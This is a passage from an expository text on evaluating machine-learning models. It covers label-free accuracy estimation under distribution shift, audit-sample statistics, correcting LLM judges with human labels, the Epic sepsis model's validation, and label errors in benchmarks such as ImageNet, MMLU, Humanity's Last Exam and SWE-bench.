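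MOVAL is intended mainly for changes in data collection, such as a new scanner. Its adjustments come from held-out data, so its estimates are reliable only if a given confidence in each class corresponds to roughly the same accuracy after the change as before. This assumption is weaker than the one required by a single adjustment for all classes, but the developer still can't check it without labels.

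Zang and colleagues make a different assumption for radar detectors, which distinguish targets from background echoes. Their method estimates the error rate from the distance between the probabilities a detector assigns to each class and the class frequencies in its training labels. This distance is roughly how much probability would have to move between classes to make the two match. In tests on measured radar data, the method consistently outperformed the other label-free estimates.

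This method should work well if the detector has started to report too many targets while their true number has stayed the same. It will give a wrong estimate if targets have become more common. In the screening example, if we treat each flag as certain, the distance between the distributions of flags and training labels grows from 8 percentage points to 40 after the shift, but under label shift the true error rate is 10% both times.

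In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an estimator assumes the wrong cause of a distribution shift. Their classifier predicted which subscribers would leave a music service. In one test, they changed the mix of users so that more were inactive. In another, they imitated a failed link between database tables by setting the recorded activity of half the users to zero, although those users were as active as before.

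They compared two estimators. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled users who resemble the new ones, and assumes that old and new users with the same recorded activity are equally likely to leave. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error in estimating the classifier's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the classifier flags with the share of flagged users who leave.

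| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity wrongly recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator was accurate when its assumption was true, but when the assumption was false, the estimator was worse than assuming no change. When both changes happened together, neither estimator helped.

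Leest and colleagues suggest monitoring the data pipeline. If engineers record which steps failed, they can reproduce those failures on old labelled data and then adjust for the change in users. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments. The method replaces part of the assumption with evidence about what went wrong, but it covers only the parts of the pipeline that engineers monitor. It also can't detect whether users with the same true activity have become more likely to leave.

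### Audit samples

A developer can avoid these assumptions by labelling a random sample of inputs from actual use, known as an audit sample. For a model with accuracy p, the 95% margin of error from n labels is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 90% and n = 384, this is 3 percentage points. For accuracy near 50%, the same 384 labels give a margin of 5 points. The number of inputs the model handles has almost no effect on the margin, so 384 labels give about the same margin for ten million inputs as for 100,000. But a hospital that wants a 3-point margin for each of four scanners needs about 384 labels from each, or 1,536 in total.

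Even if a random sample of answers contains no errors, the true error rate remains uncertain. If that rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen answers is (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1% and n is 300, this chance is about 5%, so finding no errors in 300 answers shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. If one of the 300 answers is wrong, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 answers and finding no errors.

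These calculations require a random sample. Many organisations check only the cases that a model flags as uncertain, which is sensible for finding mistakes but poor for measuring accuracy. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and flags the 1,000 it is least confident about. It is wrong on 300 of the flagged answers and 300 of the other 9,000, so its error rate is 6%, but people who check only the flagged answers will see 30%. If a shift then triples the mistakes among the unflagged answers to 900, the true error rate doubles to 12%, but the checkers will still see 30%.

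Developers can sample flagged cases more heavily if they correct for it. For example, they could check 200 flagged and 200 unflagged answers, chosen at random within each group, then weight the two error rates by the size of the groups. In the original case, this gives

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 3.3% = 6%

The method works because every answer has a known chance of selection, and that chance is never zero.

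Labels that arrive by themselves are not a random sample either. Leest and colleagues note that fraud may come to light only when a customer reports it, and that a borrower may default months after the lending decision. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan never finds out whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. An audit measures accuracy only for the period it covers, so a developer has to repeat it as the inputs change. It also measures agreement with the people who label the sample, who make mistakes too.

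### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades outputs in place of a person. A judge can grade 10,000 answers cheaply, but grading more answers doesn't make its errors cancel out.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the bias using the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose these are 90% and 70%. If a model answers 20% of questions correctly, the judge correctly accepts 18% of all answers and wrongly accepts another 24%, for a score of 42%. A model that answers 90% correctly scores 84%. Weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse, so a real improvement of 10 points raises the score by only 6.

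Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge with a random sample of answers that people have also graded. As Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write it, the estimate is

average judge score on the N other answers + average of (human score − judge score) on the n labelled answers

Suppose a judge accepts 62% of 10,000 answers. People grade a further 400 and find that 200 are right. The judge accepts 180 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones, so it accepts 60% of the sample when only 50% is right, which is 10 points too high. The corrected estimate of accuracy is 62% − 10% = 52%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the labelled sample measures the judge's average error directly.

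A bad judge can make the estimate less precise, however. The variance is

Var(judge score)/N + Var(judge score − human score)/n

and the second term is large when the judge often disagrees with people. A refinement therefore takes a weighted average of this estimate and the plain human average, with the weight chosen to minimise the variance. With the best weight, the judge can't make the result less precise than human labels alone. The weight itself has to come from the labelled answers, so this may fail when there are very few of them.

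The sensitivity-specificity correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, works backwards from the judge's error rates:

estimate = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.62 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 53.3%. The table compares the methods on the same data.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
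| Judge alone | 62% | ±1.0, ignoring bias |
| 400 human labels alone | 50% | ±4.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 52% | ±4.4 |
| The same, with the best weight | 51.2% | ±3.9 |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 53.3% | ±6.4 |

The uncorrected judge has by far the smallest margin, but it is the only method whose interval is centred on the wrong value. The sensitivity-specificity correction has a wider margin than the human labels alone, so in this case a developer would have done better to ignore the judge.

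The older correction can reuse old labels. Suppose the developers release a new model that answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge gives it 84%. Subtracting the old 10-point error gives 74%, while using the judge's old sensitivity and specificity gives the correct 90%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the share of right answers differed between the labelled set and the new data. Prediction-powered inference was biased, but the older correction was not.

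That result assumes that the judge is equally good at grading both sets of answers. A better model may make subtler mistakes, which the judge is more likely to accept. The judge's specificity would then be below 70%, and the corrected score would be too high. Dorner and colleagues therefore let the judge's error rates differ between models. Labeling a new random sample is safer whenever the model or its users change, and prediction-powered inference is also unbiased with those labels.

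### How much human labelling a judge can save

Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction is more precise than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the correction is never more precise, whatever the model's true accuracy. If both are 90%, it is more precise when the model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition for the correction to be more precise. GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

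Dorner and colleagues proved more generally that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge grades. This limit applies when people and the judge both mark each answer right or wrong. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores.

The number of human labels saved depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. With unlimited judge scores, n human labels are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels. This figure rises to 1.98 if the model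 and judge are both right 99% of the time, and it cannot exceed 2 when they are equally accurate.

This limit matters most when developers test a new model that is better than any available judge. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, judges rarely replaced more than half of the expert labels, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model, which seems achievable if the judge has an answer key or can run the code it is grading. It also applies to human judges, so if crowd workers are no more accurate than the model, their labels can replace at most half of the experts' labels.

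Uncorrected judges can even reverse a ranking of models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong and the remaining mistakes right, so it gives A 95% and B 85%, when the true scores are 85% for A and 95% for B.

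High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can still overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems. In one case, the judge's agreement with people reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a score that accounts for chance agreement and that researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". Uncorrected tests still found a false difference about 37% of the time, not the intended 5%.

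Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the correlation into a way to plan a study. Suppose a study would need n* human reviews without a judge. If a judge grades all N answers and people review a random n of them, the study is equally precise when

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²)]

For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, a judge that grades 2,000 answers reduces the number of human reviews needed to 65. Each additional judge score saves less human work, and the number of reviews cannot fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which here is 60. With a weak judge, extra grading saves very few reviews. For n* = 100 and ρ² = 0.1, doubling the number of answers the judge grades from 200 to 400 reduces the human reviews from 95 to 92.

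If the judge is no better than the model, ρ² is at most 0.5 under Dorner and colleagues' limit. An audit that would otherwise take 384 human labels then still needs at least 192.

People can also review more answers on topics where the judge is less reliable. In Kim's calculations, this cut the number of reviews by up to 12.9% when ρ² was 0.8 for one group of answers and 0.1 for the other, but by barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. The developer has to estimate ρ² from earlier data or a pilot study, and will plan too few reviews if the estimate is too high.

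Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each system in a comparison, and using a judge only if ρ² is at least about 0.4. In the simulations, using a judge at that level was as useful on average as having about 1.6 times as many human labels, while below 0.2 there was almost no gain. Developers should also adjust the judge's instructions on separate examples, just as they keep a test set out of training. Perfect agreement with human labels on 30 answers is weak evidence that a judge is accurate, since a judge that is wrong about nearly 10% of answers would achieve it one time in twenty.

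### Certifying a low failure rate

Developers sometimes only need to show that a failure rate is below a limit, for instance that a chatbot gives unsafe answers less than 5% of the time. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert that limit into one for the judge's flags:

limit on flags = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × limit on failures

If the judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and 10% of safe ones, it would flag 14% of answers from a chatbot with a 5% failure rate. The developer then subtracts a margin for chance, including uncertainty about the judge's error rates, from that 14% and certifies the chatbot only if the share of flagged answers is below the resulting threshold.

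That margin can make the test harder to pass with the judge than without it. Suppose people have labelled 400 answers, 20 of them unsafe, and the judge grades 10,000 more. Under the formula in *Noisy but Valid*, a chatbot passes if the judge flags fewer than about 11.5% of its answers. A chatbot with a true failure rate of about 1.8% has an even chance of passing. With the 400 human labels alone, the corresponding rate is about 3.2%. The difference arises because most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and 380 safe answers are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely enough. If that rate were 1%, the chatbot could pass at about 3.8%, and the judge would be worth using.

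Feng and colleagues found the same kind of gap in their experiments. Their test would have been much more powerful if the judge's error rates had been known instead of estimated. Prediction-powered methods were also more powerful than theirs, but they accept the lower power because their method gives explicit information about the judge's errors.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can often measure accuracy without an LLM judge, because their records eventually show what happened to each patient. A well-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

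Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on studies at three sites. Several studies, including an external validation that Andrew Wong and colleagues published in 2021, found that the model was poor at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies totaling 922,754 cases. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range.

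Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have worked out its own AUROC from either the pooled average or Epic's figure.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists possible reasons for the difference. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could be scored as predicting what a doctor had already noticed. This resembles the leakage in models that predict high blood pressure from blood-pressure drugs. Other possible reasons are that Epic's outcome labels did not reflect clinical criteria and that the model did not transfer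 well between hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, using scores recorded as the model ran. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. This time the results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

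Even so, one hospital's alert threshold would not have worked at another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use a threshold of 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. At the thresholds that caught 60%, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

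The results also depend on what counts as a correct prediction. The AUROCs above treat each hospital visit as one case. When the researchers tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of alerts were right. Following Epic's advice, they left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, and the model had no reliable score for them.

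By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Any of them could check the alerts against its own patient records, but Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

Those records are an imperfect standard. The researchers identified sepsis automatically, using criteria that count an infection as suspected only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised is therefore counted as not having it. An alert can also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which may add the patient to the recorded cases and make the alert look correct. Recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. However, the first version had already been sending alerts at all four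 health systems, so the earlier rates may have included the same effect.

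## Errors in the data and labels themselves

A test score measures how often a model agrees with the recorded labels. When a label is wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake, and a wrong answer that matches the label counts as correct. This applies to held-out test sets, audit samples and the hospital records behind the sepsis results.

### Where errors come from

Some errors are slips, as when an annotator loses concentration or clicks the wrong button. Others come from a lack of expertise. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give the example of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that ImageNet's validation set labels "electric ray". (Researchers commonly use that set as ImageNet's test set.)

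Vague labelling rules cause errors too. ImageNet's orangutan class is defined by both the word "orangutan" and the scientific name *Pongo pygmaeus*, which covers only the Bornean species. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) point out that a Sumatran orangutan therefore fits the first name but not the second. They also found errors caused by reusing old labels. One OOD test set for ImageNet includes pictures from another collection's "hayfield" class, although ImageNet has a class called "hay".

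*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) reports further causes of error in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Some law questions assume US rules without saying so, and their answers can go out of date when the rules change. In some chemistry questions, faulty conversion from the source turned part of the question into option A and removed option D. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

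Datasets can also contain duplicate images and class names. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, noticed repeated images in Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. ImageNet has two classes named "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, so a model that recognises the swimsuit can still be marked wrong for choosing the other class.

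### Wrong labels and contested ones

A label is wrong if it breaks the task's own definition, but many disputed labels don't. If a photograph shows a cat beside a dog and the task allows one label, "cat" and "dog" are equally good. Gema and colleagues found that two established sources conflicted on an MMLU question about how corrupt people thought Ethiopia's political parties were in 2013. Developers can correct a wrong label, but they should drop a contested question or accept more than one answer, because relabeling it would only replace one defensible answer with another.

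It can take a lot of work to tell whether an image belongs to any of a dataset's classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier project had left without an ImageNet class after relabelling all 50,000. Two trained annotators reviewed them and could consult a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures from similar classes. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements. They concluded that 655 images showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 962 showed an ImageNet object. They could not settle on a label for the other 980, or 37.7%, some of which were too degraded to judge. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of the 2,597 images as belonging to no ImageNet class, rather than uncertain, but 197 of these turned out to contain an ImageNet object.

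### Errors that a random split hides

Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong, and a model is right 98% of the time. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the label errors, its score is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%

The second term covers pictures where both the model and the label are wrong. With only two classes, the two wrong answers match, so the model's answer counts as correct.

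Now suppose the wrong labels follow a pattern because the annotators took every hairless cat for a dog, and hairless cats make up 5% of the pictures. A random split puts about the same share in the training set, so a second model learns to call them dogs. It is right on 95% of the pictures but scores 100%, because the test labels contain the same mistake. A developer who compares the scores will choose the second model, even though it makes two and a half times as many mistakes as the first.

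Unrelated errors do much less harm to such comparisons. At a 5% error rate, they shrink a true difference of one point between two models to 0.9 points, but the better model still scores higher on average. Patterned errors can make the worse model score higher, and a larger test set won't fix this, because it will contain the same share of hairless cats labelled "dog". An audit sample reveals the problem only if the people who label it don't make the same mistake.

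### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use a model's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong. For a collection of foxes and dogs, the method works like this:

1. Divide the images into four parts, train a model on three of them, and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat until every image has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.
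2. For each class, take the images with that label and average the probability that the model gives the class. This average is the class's threshold. Suppose it is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs.
3. Count an image as a probable dog if its probability of being a dog reaches 0.8, and as a probable fox if its probability of being a fox reaches 0.6. An image labelled "fox" with a 90% probability of being a dog is probably mislabelled. An image with probabilities of 30% for fox and 70% for dog reaches neither threshold, so it doesn't count.
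4. Scale the counts up to the size of the class. If 1,000 images have the label "fox", and 800 count as foxes and 50 as dogs, the estimated number of mislabelled images is 1,000 × 50/850, or about 59. Then rank the images by how far the probability of the recorded label falls below that of the best alternative, and flag the top 59.

Separate thresholds matter because a network may be overconfident about one class. A single cut-off would then assign too many images to that class.

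Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the predictions are accurate enough and the chance of an error depends only on the true class. For example, annotators can confuse foxes with dogs more often than with cats, but every fox must be equally likely to be mislabeled. The hairless cats violate this assumption. If a model has learned to classify them as dogs, its predictions will match the wrong labels, so the method won't flag them. The method is good at finding labels inconsistent with the rest of the data, but consistent mistakes are the most likely to mislead a developer choosing between models.

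*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the label errors that confident learning found in CIFAR-10, a dataset of ordinary images, with the ones that people recognised, and the two did not match well.

### An audit of ten test sets

In the 2021 audit, Northcutt and colleagues applied confident learning to ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. They showed each flagged example to five crowd workers, with the recorded label and the model's alternative. The workers could choose either label, both or neither. The researchers counted the recorded label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it alone. The table gives six of the ten sets.

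| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. The highest rate was about 10%, in a collection of quick drawings. An algorithm flagged labels that were probably wrong, and crowd workers then checked flagged labels by hand. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, so a developer who had deleted or changed every flagged label would have lost or corrupted many correct labels.

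The ImageNet figure includes contested labels as well as wrong ones. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors, the workers agreed on the model's label instead of the original for 1,428, or about half. In 597 cases they saw both objects, in 293 they saw neither, and in 598 no answer got a majority.

Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, including 1,000 that the method had not flagged, and spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with five for the crowd workers. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged images. Because unflagged images make up 89% of the set, this raises the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%. But more than half of the unflagged images with problems fit both suggested labels. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly should have had the alternative label.

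When the researchers corrected or removed the bad labels, the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full benchmark stayed essentially the same. On the 1,428 images with a clear correction, however, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large network, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, like the second model in the cat-dog example.

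Part of that reversal may come from how the researchers chose the images. They used a ResNet-50 to flag ImageNet errors, and counted an image as having a clear correction only if people agreed with that network's alternative label. This favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably also the similar ResNet-18. The researchers also gradually removed correctly labelled images to imitate noisier data. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set, up from 2.9% originally. A developer with carefully labelled data can therefore probably trust the ranking, but one with much noisier data should correct the test labels before choosing a model.

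### MMLU

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, tracing the original source where they could. After weighting for the size of each subject, they estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. In virology the figure was 57%, and about a third of the questions there had the wrong answer recorded. For example, the recorded answer to a question about the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks is to send EU and US army teams to West Africa.

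The ten models in the comparison scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. Much of the shortfall came from errors in the answer key, so the original scores made the best language models of 2024 look poor at virology.

Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rank, but these are much less reliable. Only 43 of the 100 virology questions were free of errors, and on those 43 the best of the ten models answered just three more questions correctly than the worst.

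In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Correct reasoning should not lead to a wrong recorded answer, so the researchers suggest that the models may have memorised the questions and answers from their training data. A test with known errors can help reveal this contamination.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Developers have largely replaced MMLU with harder tests, which are also harder to check. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and a question went to human reviewers only if leading models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models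 failed.

This filter removes easy questions, but it also concentrates errors. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer recorded, and the models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers had to find such errors, but they did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

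FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used its own literature-search agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the recorded answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. For a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, the recorded answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever existed and that it is probably a solid.

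Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who created the benchmark, replied in a revised version of their preprint, *Humanity’s Last Exam*. They had commissioned another review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, which found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They compared this to the disagreement among doctors on difficult medical questions. The figure rose to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as doubtful. Even at 18%, small differences between high scores on these subjects would mean little.

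*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models attempted the question eight times, and internal reviewers made the decision. The reviewers approved 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to others that seemed repairable, and the reviewers accepted 1,143 revisions. They left the other 689 as uncertain, for example because experts still disagreed or the answer depended on unstated assumptions.

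More than 668 of the original answers may have been right, because Zhai and colleagues also corrected formatting and explanations, and they were cautious about subjects where they could not verify answers objectively. Still, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Some of that gain may come from the method, since the reviewers used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which could make the corrected answers closer to what models tend to say.

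### SWE-bench Verified

In coding benchmarks, automated tests take the place of labels. SWE-bench gives a model a reported fault in a real program, and the model's repair counts as correct only if it passes tests the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 such problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Less than two years later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

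- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task did not mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair fails if its author chose another name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These flaws affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests required but the task description omitted. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Tests that require unstated details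 therefore give higher scores to models that have seen the answer, much as the mislabelled hairless cats give a higher score to a model that has learned the annotators' mistake.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, and a pipeline that relied mainly on AI agents flagged 27.4%.

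Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. The first audit was unlikely to find these tests because it covered only problems that a model often failed. To find out whether a score is too high, developers also have to check the answers that passed.

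### Errors in OOD benchmarks

OOD benchmarks also depend on a label for whether each image belongs to a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet and excluded unclear cases from the count. In three of the sets, more than half of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class: Places (59.5%), Species (57.0%) and the easier half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (53.4%). The share was 25.6% for Textures, where pictures of stripes often show a zebra, and only 2.5% for a set of plants from iNaturalist.

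In some cases, a whole class overlapped with an ImageNet class, as with "hayfield" and "hay". In others, an ImageNet object was in the picture by chance, such as a plate beside a table knife. Comparing class names would reveal many of the overlapping classes but none of the chance objects, so somebody has to look at the pictures.

These errors limit how well a detector can score. A detector that treated the images of ImageNet objects in Species like other familiar images would accept about 95% of them at the usual threshold. Its FPR@95 would be about 54%, even if it rejected every image that was really OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues examined the images in Species that one strong detector appeared to get wrong, and found that more than 85% of them contained an ImageNet object.

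The errors also lower the scores of better models. A vision transformer confidently recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, beside a desert road, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to detect an OOD image. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing in the picture, so its confidence was low and the benchmark counted the image as correctly detected. In the reported comparisons, removing such images improved results more for the Mahalanobis score than for plain confidence, so the errors had hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

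To replace these test sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a collection of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and left out the ambiguous ones.

The familiar images contain errors as well. Rozumnyi and colleagues judged that 655 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images belong to none of its classes, but earlier benchmarks had counted them as familiar. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 50,000 images rejects 2,500. A perfect detector would reject all 655, and these correct rejections would be counted as false alarms, making up more than a quarter of the 2,500. In practice, every combination of model and detector that the researchers tried missed most of these images, with an FPR@95 of at least 51%. They are an unusually hard sample, because each had already convinced human annotators that it belonged to an ImageNet class.

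### Detectors trained on unreliable labels

Wrong training labels also make detectors worse. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers. They trained most of the classifiers on partly wrong labels and kept the test labels clean. For CIFAR-10, they used labels from an earlier project in which three crowd workers had labelled each image. Taking the majority vote gave 9% wrong labels, picking one worker at random gave 17%, and choosing a wrong label whenever a worker had given one gave 40%.

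When 9% of the labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all detectors and classifiers fell by more than 5%. The table gives the best AUROC that each of three detectors reached with any classifier.

| CIFAR-10 training labels | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.936 |
| 9% wrong | 0.852 | 0.879 | 0.901 |
| 17% wrong | 0.851 | 0.924 | 0.877 |
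| 40% wrong | 0.825 | 0.867 | 0.863 |

Much of the harm to OOD detection comes from familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier's confidence alone was typically no better than chance at separating these images from OOD ones, even when the classifier was accurate. An accurate classifier makes few such mistakes, so they barely affect the overall AUROC. Wrong training labels cause more of them, and the weakness then shows in the overall AUROC. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median AUROC of at least 0.6 when separating misclassified familiar images from OOD images.

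At the same error rate, labels that the researchers had changed at random generally hurt detection more than the crowd workers' real mistakes did. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that real mistakes cluster in certain classes and kinds of image, so the network can stay confident about the rest, while random errors lower its confidence on all familiar images. The effect on test scores is the reverse, with patterned errors doing more harm than random ones.

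Detectors that measure distance between features were the most robust to wrong labels. The Mahalanobis score worked better when the researchers computed its class averages from the full training set, errors included, than when they used a much smaller set with clean labels. A developer with a limited budget for checking may therefore benefit more from correcting the test labels first, because more data can make up for some label errors in training but not in testing.

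## What people and models catch when they check

People confirmed most of the label errors described so far, often after a model had flagged the examples. Models can now do much of the confirming too. Whether people are still needed depends on which errors people and models each miss, and whether they miss the same ones.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

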